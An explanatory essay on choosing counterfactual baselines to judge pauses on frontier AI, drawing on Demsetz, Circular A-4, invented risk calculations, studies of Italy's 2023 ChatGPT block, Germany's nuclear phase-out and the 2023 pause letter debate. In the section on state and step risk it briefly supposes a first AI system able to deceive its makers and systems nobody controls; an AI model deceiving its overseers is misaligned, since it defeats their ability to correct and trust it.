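# Counterfactual baselines for judging pauses and restrictions on frontier AI

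## What a pause is compared with

A pause on frontier AI halts the training of more capable models, either for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of making stronger ones. A pause is one kind of restriction, which is any legal or voluntary limit on developing, releasing or using AI models. Another is pacing, which uses rules to slow the growth of frontier capability without necessarily stopping it. Supporters of such measures mostly fear that developers will build systems they cannot control before anyone has learned how to make them safe. Opponents argue that delay postpones benefits, that rivals would carry on regardless, and that enforcement would concentrate power.

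Someone who says that a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe, or would give China the lead, is comparing a world with the pause to one without it. The claim stays vague until they describe the second world in some detail. Policy analysts call this second world the baseline, and they compare a measure with it to work out what the measure changes. A related term, counterfactual, means what would have happened, or would happen, without the measure. People who argue about pauses use several different baselines, often without saying so, and two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can reach opposite conclusions for that reason alone.

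Suppose the US government proposes to bar American companies from training any model stronger than today's for two years. Compared with the present, the proposal changes almost nothing, because people keep the models they have and the dangerous systems it would prevent do not exist yet. The change is large compared with where development is heading, because American companies forgo two years of stronger models, along with the medical research and weapons risks those models would have brought, and Chinese laboratories close some of the gap. The proposal looks inadequate next to a treaty under which every country stops and none cheats. It may also look clumsy next to a law that lets companies train stronger models once they pass safety tests, provided that Congress would pass the law and the tests would work.

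The *status quo baseline* is the present state of the world, held fixed. Comparing a pause or restriction with it shows how things would differ from today. This matters to someone who has to give up something they now have, but the baseline is poorly suited to a technology that changes by the month. The *no-action forecast* is the world as one expects it to develop without the measure, including how other actors behave. Comparing the measure with this forecast shows what the measure would change. For frontier AI, the forecast is often close to full speed, meaning development with no restriction beyond those already in force. The two can differ, though, because companies may slow down voluntarily and legislatures may pass some other rule.

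The *ideal alternative* is an option that would be better if everyone complied and nothing went wrong, whether or not it is achievable. It is the baseline for deciding what people should work towards. The *best feasible alternative* is the best other option that the decision-maker could bring about, and it is the baseline for deciding whether to adopt the measure. Comparing a measure with this alternative is a stricter test than comparing it with doing nothing. A pause might prevent more harm than it causes and still be a mistake, because the same political effort could have produced a testing law that did more good.

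### Real institutions and ideal ones

The economist Harold Demsetz gave the standard warning about ideal baselines in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). He was criticizing a 1962 essay in which Kenneth Arrow argued that a market economy would spend too little on invention. Arrow gave three reasons. Research is risky, and firms can only imperfectly pass the risk on. Inventors capture only part of the value of what they find. And since an idea costs almost nothing to share, charging for it keeps people from using it. Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, should pay for much of the research.

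Demsetz objected to the inference because Arrow had shown only that markets fall short of a theoretical optimum, which nobody can choose. He wrote that economists who argue this way present the choice as one between "an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement", and he called this the nirvana approach. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with other real institutions, each with its own defects.

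He also named three fallacies that the nirvana approach encourages. "The grass is always greener" means finding fault with the market and assuming, without checking, that government would do better. "The free lunch" means treating uninsured risks as waste while ignoring what insurance costs to provide. "The people could be different" means blaming an arrangement for caution or opportunism that people would show under any arrangement.

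Both sides of the pause debate can be criticized for comparing a realistic version of the policy they oppose with an idealized version of the one they favor. An advocate who lists the failings of the current race between companies and then recommends a global halt is comparing a real race with an idealized halt. In a real halt, inspectors would miss violations and some governments would cheat. An opponent makes the same mistake by listing those enforcement problems and then recommending full speed, on the assumption that the most careful company will lead and plenty of safety research will be done along the way.

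Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes on this subject in his own name, makes the two comparisons separately. He first imagines restraint that binds every relevant developer, is started and stopped with good judgement, and has hardly any side effects beyond the delay. Under those conditions, he expects several years of restraint on superintelligence to be worthwhile. He then considers restraint under realistic conditions, where signatories may cheat in secret, some countries may never sign, governments may design the scheme badly, and enforcement may concentrate power. He still favours building the ability to slow down, but he accepts that these problems could outweigh the benefits of the forms of restraint actually on offer, even while a significant risk of losing control of AI remains.

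Demsetz's warning is easy to misuse, because every existing institution was once a proposal, and "unrealistic" often means only that nobody has tried. Carlsmith thinks that people who dismiss international restraint give too much weight to today's politics. He takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares the example of the Second World War, for which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. The example is good evidence of what frightened states can do, but weaker evidence that rivals would agree on AI, since the Allies had a common enemy and here the rivals would have to restrain each other. It makes sense to judge an ideal alternative by how likely anyone is to achieve it and what people would have to give up in the attempt.

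### Counting on failure

Demsetz's approach takes people as they are, which gets awkward when the person deciding is also the one who will fail. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter illustrate the problem with Professor Procrastinate, who must decide whether to accept an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best course is to accept and write the review, and nothing prevents him from doing both. But if he accepts, he will in fact keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst result. If he declines, someone less suited will write an adequate review.

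Possibilists say that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that he should not, because one has to judge accepting by what would actually happen if he accepted. They still hold that he ought to both accept and write, since that is the best combination open to him, but they deny that he ought to accept, given that he will not write. This sounds odd, because it gives him a duty to do two things together but no duty to do one of them. Critics of actualism add that it lets people escape obligations by being unreliable enough. Critics of possibilism object that someone who follows its advice only halfway predictably ends up with the worst outcome.

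Suppose a government is in the professor's position. It could pause AI development for two years and spend the time on safety research, but its record makes it plain that it would announce the pause and then underfund the research. A possibilist would assess the pause together with the research, while an actualist would assess the pause alone. The actualist's forecast seems the right one for choosing a policy, because the consequences fall on people who had no part in the government's failure. The possibilist's standard remains useful for assigning blame. The government can also often change the option itself. If it writes the research budget into the same law as the pause, it has a different option with a different forecast, much as the professor might ask the editor to hold him to a penalty.

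How to account for other people's failings is less controversial. Possibilism concerns what an agent can itself do, and no agent can perform another's acts. If Chinese laboratories would keep training during an American pause, possibilists and actualists agree that the US government has to include that in its forecast, though it may be able to influence what the laboratories do. The word "we" causes confusion here, because humanity could "all just stop" in the sense that the professor could write his review, but no single government or company could make everyone stop. Someone who says that "we" should pause because a universal pause would be best may be giving possibilist advice to humanity as if it were a single agent, which it is not.

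### How governments set a baseline

Officials who write regulations regularly face a milder version of these problems and have written rules for handling them. In the United States, federal agencies must estimate the benefits and costs of major regulations, using the method in Circular A-4 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The version in force dates from September 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023, but President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the older version. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of the draft revision, writes that the circular has provided a durable framework through six administrations.

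Under the 2003 text, the baseline should be a no-action forecast, "the best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action". Analysts have to consider how the market will evolve, how outside conditions will change, what other regulations are coming, and how far firms will comply with existing ones. They may conclude that the world without the rule will resemble the present, but only as the result of a forecast. Where several baselines are reasonable and the choice would significantly change the result, they should consider measuring the rule's effects against more than one.

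Whittington, an academic who commented on the 2023 revision, gives the example of a regulator that caps rising emissions of a pollutant at today's level. The cap achieves nothing compared with the present, because emissions stay the same, but it prevents the entire rise that was forecast. A pause on frontier AI also holds something at its present level that would otherwise grow, so a status quo baseline hides both the harms the pause prevents and the benefits it forgoes.

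If the regulator later tightens the cap, it is fair to ask both what the tightening adds to the old cap and what the two together achieve compared with no regulation. Whittington wants agencies to report both comparisons, and warns against taking the benefits from one and the costs from the other. An advocate of an AI pause might make this mistake where a testing law already exists, by crediting the pause with everything the two measures achieve together while counting only the extra cost of the pause.

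He also favours publishing several baselines as standard practice, partly because nobody knows the future. The groups affected may also disagree about the science or about who has a right to what, and they will not accept an analysis as legitimate if it leaves out their baseline. Using several baselines also guards against bias, since an analyst who wants a rule to look good can forecast a grim world without it. In the case of AI, an analyst could justify almost any pause by forecasting near-certain disaster if development continues at full speed, or reject every pause by forecasting smooth progress.

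Agencies do not always follow the guidance. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, scored the baselines in 72 US regulations from 2008 to 2010 on a scale from 0 to 5. The average score was 2.4. Four regulations scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing, and another 15 scored one because the agency asserted a baseline without analysis or evidence. These were mostly ordinary rules about matters far easier to forecast than AI.

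European Commission officials also compare options with a scenario in which current policy continues and the problem develops accordingly. Under the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), they should assess significant impacts in words and "quantitatively if possible". The Commission published a reform of its rule-making on 28 April 2026, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, and says that the changes will enter the guidelines and the toolbox gradually. One complaint in *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?*, by the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, is that the reform does not systematically count the costs of inaction, such as pollution. The American order of 2025 raises a similar concern because it caps the total cost of new regulations, and officials can apply such a cap without forecasting the harm that a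 rule would prevent.

Older American guidance on environmental impact statements, from the Council on Environmental Quality, has the clearest treatment of how others respond. Under CEQ (1981), an agency should include the consequences of other people's actions in its no-action case if its refusal to act would predictably lead to them. For example, if refusing permission for a railway line to a facility would lead to a new road and more lorries, the analysis should count the lorries. The council has since withdrawn the document, but the same reasoning applies directly to AI laboratories and their rivals.

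### Finding the realistic alternatives

Most of this guidance starts from an already drafted rule. With a pause, where every option carries serious harm, the analyst first has to find the alternatives, beginning by identifying who decides. A company can stop its own training. The US government can stop companies on its territory and restrict chip exports. Neither can stop a laboratory in China. The options also depend on the decision-maker's position in the race. Carlsmith distinguishes a developer that "burns a lead", slowing down for safety work while staying in front, from one that drops out of the race and falls behind. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of another in capability, so only those who are ahead have the option of burning one.

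The next step is to list what that actor can bring about, which usually includes more than "pause" and "full speed". A government might let companies release models step by step and correct the harms that appear. It might legislate for a conditional pause, which begins only when a model crosses a stated threshold in tests of dangerous ability and ends when the developer shows that it has dealt with the danger. It might ban training above a fixed amount of computing power, either for some years or permanently. These options differ in their effects and in how hard they are to get adopted. Unlike a conditional pause, an immediate halt requires people to give up what they are doing now.

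If an outcome is outside the actor's power, the list should include the attempt to achieve it. For example, Washington can choose to negotiate for a joint pause with Beijing, with some chance of success, but can't choose the joint pause itself. The 1981 guidance complicates this by requiring agencies to analyse reasonable alternatives even outside their own jurisdiction, because Congress might read the analysis and change the law. Similarly, a minister who reads a memo from a laboratory's safety team may be able to adopt an option that the team cannot. Feasibility also changes over time, so a treaty that no government would sign this year may become possible after a serious accident.

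The next step is to forecast how others would respond with and without the measure. One quantity to estimate is displacement, the share of the restricted activity that moves to developers or places the restriction does not reach. Another is catch-up time, how long a follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. Catch-up time can differ from the length of the lead. A follower that is a year behind may need less than a year because it can copy methods the leader had to discover, or more than a year if it depends on chips it can no longer buy. Rivals' choices may also depend on what they expect of each other, so a government that publicly predicts defection can help cause it.

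Each option needs its own estimate of harms and their probabilities, covering the same period and the same kinds of harm. Continuing at full speed may lead to systems that nobody controls, or that criminals and states misuse. A national pause may let a less careful rival overtake, or may build up an "overhang" of unused progress that arrives all at once when the pause ends. An international halt may concentrate power in whoever enforces it. Delay also means losing benefits, including better medicine that would have prevented deaths. A decision about a single model should use the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what people could already do without it.

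No one will know these probabilities well, so the last step is to test whether changing them would change the ranking, by finding the probability at which two options switch places. If every plausible estimate lies on one side of that value, disagreement about the number does not affect the choice. Otherwise, the analyst knows that the probability needs more research.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government leads in frontier AI and has one serious rival. Its advisers estimate the risk of global catastrophe under four scenarios.

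| Course of events | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 20% |
| National pause, and the country keeps its lead | 14% |
| National pause, and the rival overtakes | 23% |
| Joint pause by both countries | 8% |

A national pause that keeps the lead intact is safer than continuing at full speed because researchers get more time before the next generation of models. A pause that lets a rival overtake is more dangerous than full speed because the rival is less careful. The government can choose to pause, but it cannot choose which of these outcomes follows. An advocate who quotes 14% and a critic who quotes 23% are each using only one of the two rows that describe a national pause.

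Let *q* be the chance that the rival overtakes during the pause. The risk of the national pause is then 14(1 − *q*) + 23*q*, or 14 + 9*q*, in percentage points. This is below the 20 points of full speed when *q* is less than two thirds. If the advisers put *q* at one third, the pause carries a risk of 17%. The two sides do not need to agree on *q*, since someone who thinks it is 10% and someone who thinks it is 50% should both prefer this pause to full speed.

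A third adviser objects that the national pause is a distraction, since a joint pause would bring the risk down to 8%. The national pause, at 17%, is nine points worse than a joint pause and three points better than full speed. Both comparisons are correct, but the government cannot choose a joint pause on its own. It can only continue at full speed and hold out for a deal. If the chance of a deal is *d*, holding out carries a percentage risk of 8*d* + 20(1 − *d*), or 20 − 12*d*, which is below 17 only if *d* exceeds one quarter. The adviser therefore has to argue that a deal is more likely than that, not just that it would be better.

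Holding out for a deal beats a national pause only if the deal is likely enough, and that threshold depends on the chance of being overtaken. If the chance of being overtaken is one half, the pause carries a risk of 18.5%, and holding out is better once the chance of a deal exceeds one eighth. If there is no danger of being overtaken, the pause carries a risk of 14%, and the chance of a deal must exceed one half. These figures assume that running at full speed during the talks adds no danger if the talks succeed. If it adds two percentage points, a successful deal leaves a risk of 10%, and the original threshold of one quarter rises to three tenths.

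The argument leaves out the option of pausing and negotiating at the same time. If pausing leaves the chance of a deal, *d*, unchanged, this option carries a risk of 17 − 9*d* percent, which is lower than the 20 − 12*d* percent for holding out at full speed unless a deal is certain. The case for holding out therefore depends on a further claim that pausing would make a deal less likely, perhaps because the rival has less reason to sign once the leader has stopped. That may be true. If a pause cut the chance of a deal to 20%, pausing and negotiating would carry a 15.2% risk, and holding out would have the lower risk only if full speed kept the chance of a deal above 40%.

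The table counts only the risk of catastrophe. If the government considered the benefits lost through a pause equivalent to one extra point of risk, the pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken were below five ninths rather than two thirds, a modest change. If it considered them equivalent to six points or more, it would reject the national pause even if it were certain to keep its lead.

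### Danger by the month and danger by the step

A single figure such as 20% also doesn't show how the danger depends on time. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk accrues with each month spent at a given level of capability. If criminals can use today's models to help make a weapon, every month those models are in circulation brings another chance that someone succeeds. Step risk comes from each advance to a higher level, however long the advance takes. Switching on the first system able to deceive its makers would be one such step. Bostrom compared step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

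A pause adds state risk by lengthening the stay at the present level. It reduces step risk only if people use the time to make the next step safer, so funding research during a pause matters as much as the pause itself.

In another invented example, the state risk at the present level is 0.1% a month, and the next step carries a 10% risk if developers take it now. The higher level adds no monthly risk once they reach it safely. A year's pause then adds about 1.2 percentage points of state risk. If a year of safety work lowers the step risk to 7%, the total risk with the pause is about 8.1%, which is less than the 10% risk of going ahead now. If the work lowers the step risk only to about 8.9%, the total risk is the same either way. With a smaller improvement, the pause raises the total risk.

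The value of a pause also depends on what is assumed about the higher capability level. If stronger models in public hands would carry their own monthly risk, each month of pause also avoids a month of that risk, so the pause has some value even if the safety research fails. The level at which a pause begins matters for the same reason. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the risk of a biological catastrophe rises as AI spreads the relevant abilities and defences lag behind, and he counts this as one argument for pausing earlier, if anyone is going to pause at all. But a later pause gives researchers stronger models to study, so each month of delay may reduce the risk of the next step by more.

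## Two bans whose effects were measured: ChatGPT in Italy and nuclear power in Germany

Hardly anyone has measured the effects of a pause on frontier training, so forecasters have to learn their methods from restrictions whose effects researchers could observe. Two of the best studied are Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023 and Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Researchers studying Italy could use neighbouring countries without a block as their baseline. Economists studying Germany's phase-out instead had to model what would have happened if the country had kept its reactors running.

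### Italian programmers and their neighbours

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing massive amounts of personal data to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy, responded to the authority's concerns, and restored the service on 28 April.

The block was useful to economists because the Italian regulator imposed it suddenly and on everyone in the country at once. When people choose whether to use a tool, those who adopt it tend to differ from those who don't in skill, motivation or the work they have to do, and it is hard to separate the tool's effect from the effect of those differences.

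Three weeks into the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) released *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, which compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France. The data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together.

Their method, difference-in-differences, uses each group's average before and after the block. Suppose that Italian developers went from 100 contributions a day in the week before the block to 90 in the week after, while developers in Austria and France, who still had ChatGPT, went from 120 to 116 (the numbers are invented). The second week ran up to Easter, so the Italians may have slowed down even without the block. If they too would have slowed down by four, they would have made 96 contributions a day, and the block reduced their contributions by six a day rather than the full 10.

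The two groups' productivity must change in step when there is no block, though one group can be more productive than the other. This assumption is called parallel trends. Researchers cannot check it for the period of the block, because they cannot observe the same Italians with ChatGPT at the same time. They check whether the groups changed in step before the block. They also run placebo tests, in which they pretend that the block happened in some earlier week and see whether the method finds an effect where there was none.

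After Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, the chance of publishing a release (a finished version of a program that others can install) on a given day fell by about half, from roughly 2.4%, among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. The drop lasted two working days, and the estimates for the next three showed no significant effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky described this as a 50% fall in output, which overstates the result because releases are rare and their broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change.

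Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studies more than 36,000 developers, adds Spain to the comparison group, and looks at whether each person produced any output on each of the four working days before the block and the four after. They found no significant effect on output across all Italian developers, although the developers became less likely to close "issues" (reported bugs or outstanding tasks).

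The effects differed by experience. Developers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about two percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of these developers' proposed changes. The gain peaked on the second working day. More experienced developers produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave beginners faulty code that they were slow to notice and repair. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, the rise in accepted changes remains clear, but the rise in output becomes much less certain.

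Even the finding of no overall effect depends on how one forecasts Italian activity without the block. In their main estimate, Kreitmeir and Raschky let Italy and the comparison countries each follow a separate straight-line trend, although eight working days provide little data for estimating a trend. In an alternative version without those trends, the block made Italian developers as a whole about 5% more likely to produce output on a given day, a statistically significant increase.

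### A longer study with the opposite result for beginners

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the eight weeks before the same block, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, and matched Italians with foreign developers who had similar profiles, past activity and programming languages. They measured productivity by counting new projects, code changes and proposed changes. Productivity fell by 6.4% during the block and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Among the quarter of users who had joined most recently, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. Everyone else's productivity did not change significantly.

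One team found that beginners did better without ChatGPT, and the other found that they did much worse. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing, since software projects go through weeks of design, coding and testing, and a study of a few days can miss the effect. Timing can't fully explain it, because their own week-by-week estimates show a fall of about 8% for Italian developers in the first week of the block, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The teams also used different comparison countries, statistical adjustments and definitions of inexperience. One counted the newest quarter of accounts as inexperienced, and the other counted roughly the newer half. Nobody has shown which of these choices accounts for the gap. The longer study is better evidence for the full month and suggests a modest average loss, but the effect on beginners remains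 unsettled.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, makes a tighter comparison between financial analysts in Italy and foreign analysts who covered the same firm. The Italian analysts used less AI during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. Since both groups followed the same firm, news about the firm can't easily explain the difference.

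### Getting round the block

Many Italians looked for ways around the block, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, the share of Google searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky expected from the pattern in other EU countries. The increase averaged 21 points over the working week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%.

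Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion did not distort their results, because they got similar estimates from the first week alone, when they thought few people would have found a workaround. That is a weak test, because search interest in workarounds peaked on the first working day. They have better evidence that few developers switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant that remained available in Italy. Developers lost about as much productivity in programming languages that Copilot supported as in those it did not.

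Some people in the blocked group evaded the block and still had ChatGPT, so the measured effect understates how much the tool helps programmers. An estimate of what the Italian block did, however, should include evasion, because evasion was part of the block's effect. A government deciding whether to adopt a restriction needs an estimate of the restriction's effect, evasion included, because the result will depend on how far people obey it.

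All of these studies measured losses from the block. None estimated its effect on privacy, which it was meant to protect, so they can't establish whether it was worthwhile. That also depends on what else the regulator could have done, such as ordering OpenAI to make changes by a deadline while leaving the service running. If OpenAI would have complied with such an order, the block achieved very little to justify the lost work. But if OpenAI acted only because it had lost access to a national market, the changes were a result of the block.

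### Modelling a Germany that kept its reactors

After Fukushima, Germany immediately shut almost half of its nuclear plants and decided to close the rest by 2022. Difference-in-differences would work badly here because Germany trades electricity with its neighbours. Closing German reactors also changed what foreign power stations produced, so the neighbours were no longer an unaffected comparison group.

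*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) instead used a machine-learning model, trained on hourly records of power plant operations, to estimate how each plant's output varies with grid conditions such as demand. If the closed reactors had kept running, they would have met part of that demand, and the model estimates how much each of the other plants would have produced to supply the rest. The difference between this estimate and the plants' output with the reactors closed is the effect of the phase-out, from which the paper calculates the cost of the extra fuel, imports and pollution.

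"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. It put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

Their earlier working paper estimated a higher cost of roughly $12 billion a year, with over 70% of it coming from 1,100 excess deaths, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports that pollution accounted for $8.7 billion of a $12.2 billion total, which works out at about $7.9 million per death. The total therefore depends heavily on the money value that economists give to a death. The 1,100 deaths and the $12 billion both come from the working paper, so pairing the deaths with the published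 €3 billion to €8 billion mixes two sets of estimates.

A larger estimate comes from the campaign group WePlanet, whose *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) attributes 24,000 premature deaths and, by March 2026, 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide to the phase-out. The deaths average about 1,600 a year over 15 years. This estimate deserves more caution than the economists' estimate, both because it comes from a campaign group and because the longer a modelled history runs, the less it can rely on how the grid worked when the reactors closed. If Germany had kept its reactors, it would probably have built and closed different power stations over those 15 years.

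### Accidents, waste and the power that replaced the reactors

Defenders of the phase-out count among its benefits the accidents it might have prevented and the radioactive waste it avoided. Closing a reactor avoids only the waste it would still have produced. Germany has to store the existing waste either way, so that cost can't count in favour of the closures.

Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that the closures would seem worthwhile only to policymakers who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident. Suppose that a major accident would cost €500 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration. Preventing accidents would then be enough to justify a yearly cost of €3 billion only if the closed reactors would have had at least a 0.6% chance of such an accident each year, or about one every 170 years. At €8 billion, the chance would have to be 1.6%, or about one every 60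 years. Someone who gives extra weight to disasters that make whole regions uninhabitable could reasonably accept the closures at lower odds, but would need to say how much extra weight, since deaths from coal smoke are also irreversible.

The comparison so far assumes that Germany would otherwise have kept its reactors. The phase-out looks worse compared with a plan to close coal plants first, which would have avoided the extra smoke and also removed some of the existing pollution. That plan is a fair baseline only if a German government could have carried it out. In 2011 the public was alarmed about reactors, and closing coal plants would have eliminated jobs in mining regions.

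Comparing the phase-out with a faster expansion of renewable energy is trickier. Suppose a country gets 20 units of electricity from its reactors and 50 from coal, each unit from coal causes 50 deaths a year, and wind farms about to open will supply another 10 units (the numbers are again invented). If the country keeps its reactors, the wind farms replace some of the coal, which falls to 40 units and causes 2,000 deaths a year. If it closes the reactors, the wind farms fill half the gap and coal fills the rest, rising to 60 units and causing 3,000 deaths a year. The closures therefore cause 1,000 more deaths a year.

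But perhaps nobody would have built the wind farms if the reactors had stayed open. In that case, a country that kept its reactors would have gone on burning 50 units of coal, with 2,500 deaths a year, and the closures caused 500 extra deaths a year. If the closures had led to 20 units of new wind power, they would have caused none. The speed at which Germany built wind and solar power after 2011 is therefore not enough to defend the closures, because Germany might have built some or all of it anyway. But an estimate that assumes the same amount of construction with or without the closures will overstate the damage if the closures sped it up.

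This criticism of the phase-out holds even if nuclear power is unsafe. A restriction can remove a real danger and still do net harm if people replace the restricted technology with a more harmful one, as they did here with coal. Judging a restriction therefore requires a separate estimate of the harm from the replacement. For AI, this includes harm from any work that moves to less careful developers.

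### Why a pause on frontier training is harder to measure

Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group that the restriction does not affect. French programmers could serve as one when Italians lost ChatGPT, because they could work much as before. But frontier AI has only a few developers, and they respond to one another. If American companies stopped training frontier models, Chinese laboratories might hurry to overtake them, or might slow down because they had fewer new methods to copy. In either case, their progress during the pause would not show how AI would have developed without it. A worldwide pause would leave no comparison group.

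The outcome of an AI pause is also much harder to observe. Researchers in Italy could follow thousands of people whose work varied from day to day. The catastrophe that supporters of a pause want to prevent may never happen, with or without the pause, and could happen only once if it ended human civilisation. A few years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of whether the pause had lowered the risk.

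A baseline can be modelled without a comparison group if the system stays much the same. German coal plants worked much the same way after the nuclear closures as before, and every hour of operation added data on how they responded to demand. The AI models that a pause would prevent have no operating record, and their abilities and dangers may differ from those of any existing model. An analyst can extrapolate from present trends, but has to assume that they continue at levels of capability nobody has yet observed.

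## The six-month pause proposed in March 2023

No laboratory or government adopted the six-month pause proposed in March 2023, the best-known proposal to pause frontier AI. We know what happened without the pause, so analysts have to estimate what would have happened with it. This differs from Italy's block on ChatGPT, which took effect and left economists to estimate what would have happened without the restriction.

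The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed the pause in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It published the letter on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute's website lists 31,810 signatures.

### What the signatories wanted

The open letter's signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop immediately, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Companies could go on selling their existing models and making them safer and more accurate. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable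 doubt". Developers would also help governments create regulators, track large stocks of computing power and establish liability for harm.

The signatories predicted that, without action, there would be an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. They compared this with a pause that every important developer observed, which is close to an ideal alternative. These two assumptions are hard to reconcile, because companies reckless enough to need a pause are unlikely to stop when asked.

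The Future of Life Institute's staff responded to such doubts a week later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They believed that the leading laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. If they were right, each laboratory needed only an assurance that the others would stop too. The staff conceded that the wider reforms would take longer than six months. The value of the pause therefore depended on whether it would start reforms that would not otherwise have begun.

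They also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. This is one of the few claims in the debate that later events can partly test.

### Whether rivals would stop too

Three months before the letter, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had challenged a different baseline in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the assumption that rivals would race whatever anyone did. She thought this assumption led people worried about AI to dismiss slowdowns. She used three simple games to show that whether rivals would race depends on how dangerous the AI they were competing to build would be.

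In an arms race, two players each decide whether to spend one unit on building weapons. A player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so building is always the better choice. In what Grace calls a suicide race, both players lose ten units if either builds, and nobody gains by building. In her third game, building has a 50% chance of causing that disaster and otherwise has the same payoffs as in the arms race. A player who builds alone now loses one unit on average, compared with nothing if both hold back. But if the other player builds, a player loses six units on average by building too and ten by holding back, so each does best by copying the other.

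With the same payoffs, building is always better when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never better when it is above 90%. Grace made up the payoffs, so these thresholds don't describe real laboratories, but they show why not every forecast should assume a race. In another of her models, a player whose rival cares only about speed still does best by putting everything into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer.

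The best reply is that governments act on the danger they believe in, so if they put the risk at 5%, they will race even if the true figure is 60%. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this point in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She doubted that anyone could persuade every government that AI is as hard to control as pessimists believe, and she thought each country would expect large economic and military gains from refusing to sign or from cheating.

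Grace cites human cloning as evidence that restraint is possible, because many countries have avoided it without any explicit agreement. She also cites American regulators' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine case shows that a valuable technology can stall for decades and that a badly judged restriction can do great harm. Neither case involved anything like the military advantage that Belrose expects from AI.

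Belrose explicitly distinguished the ideal pause from the one governments would probably adopt. She assumed that some Western countries would pause while others continued at a somewhat slower pace. In her scenario, much of the harm would come from the least cautious researchers moving to foreign employers and from illegal laboratories renting computers abroad. She was fairly hopeful about what would happen without a pause. She expected each model to be only modestly stronger than the last, so researchers could use well-tested models to help with alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A pause would confine that research to models no stronger than GPT-4. She noted that safety researchers had achieved little before 2020, when they had no general model to study.

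By Demsetz's standard, this comparison is lopsided too. Belrose accounted for the political failures of a pause but said much less about the failures of companies and governments when development continues at full speed. Careless developers and hostile states exist with or without a pause, so only the harm that a pause adds should count against it. The years before 2020 are also a poor guide to a 2023 pause, because researchers would have had GPT-4 to work on.

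Other participants objected that they wanted national limits only as a stopgap while governments negotiated international rules. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap does not make an agreement likely. She would have opposed even a worldwide pause. In the discussion that followed, she put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1–2%, and the chance of tyranny if governments enforced a global pause at 30–40%. On those estimates, no plausible gain in safety could justify a global pause. Someone who reversed the two estimates would reach the opposite conclusion, so most of the disagreement depends on these probabilities.

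### Whether a temporary pause would end

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same debate, was undecided about short pauses but feared that a short one would become indefinite. He estimated a 10–50% chance that society would adopt open-ended restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire.

Even without a pause, he expected every relevant country to regulate AI in some way rather than adopt laissez-faire. If that regulation would delay advanced AI by four years, a ban that delays it by ten years compared with laissez-faire adds only six years.

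Barnett's main objection was that a long ban would be hard to enforce. He estimated that roughly the amount of computation that might be enough to train human-level AI, if developers found efficient enough methods, already cost only about $1 million. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if an international ban made chips about ten times as expensive, a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Enforcing the ban for several decades would then, he argued, require something like a global police state.

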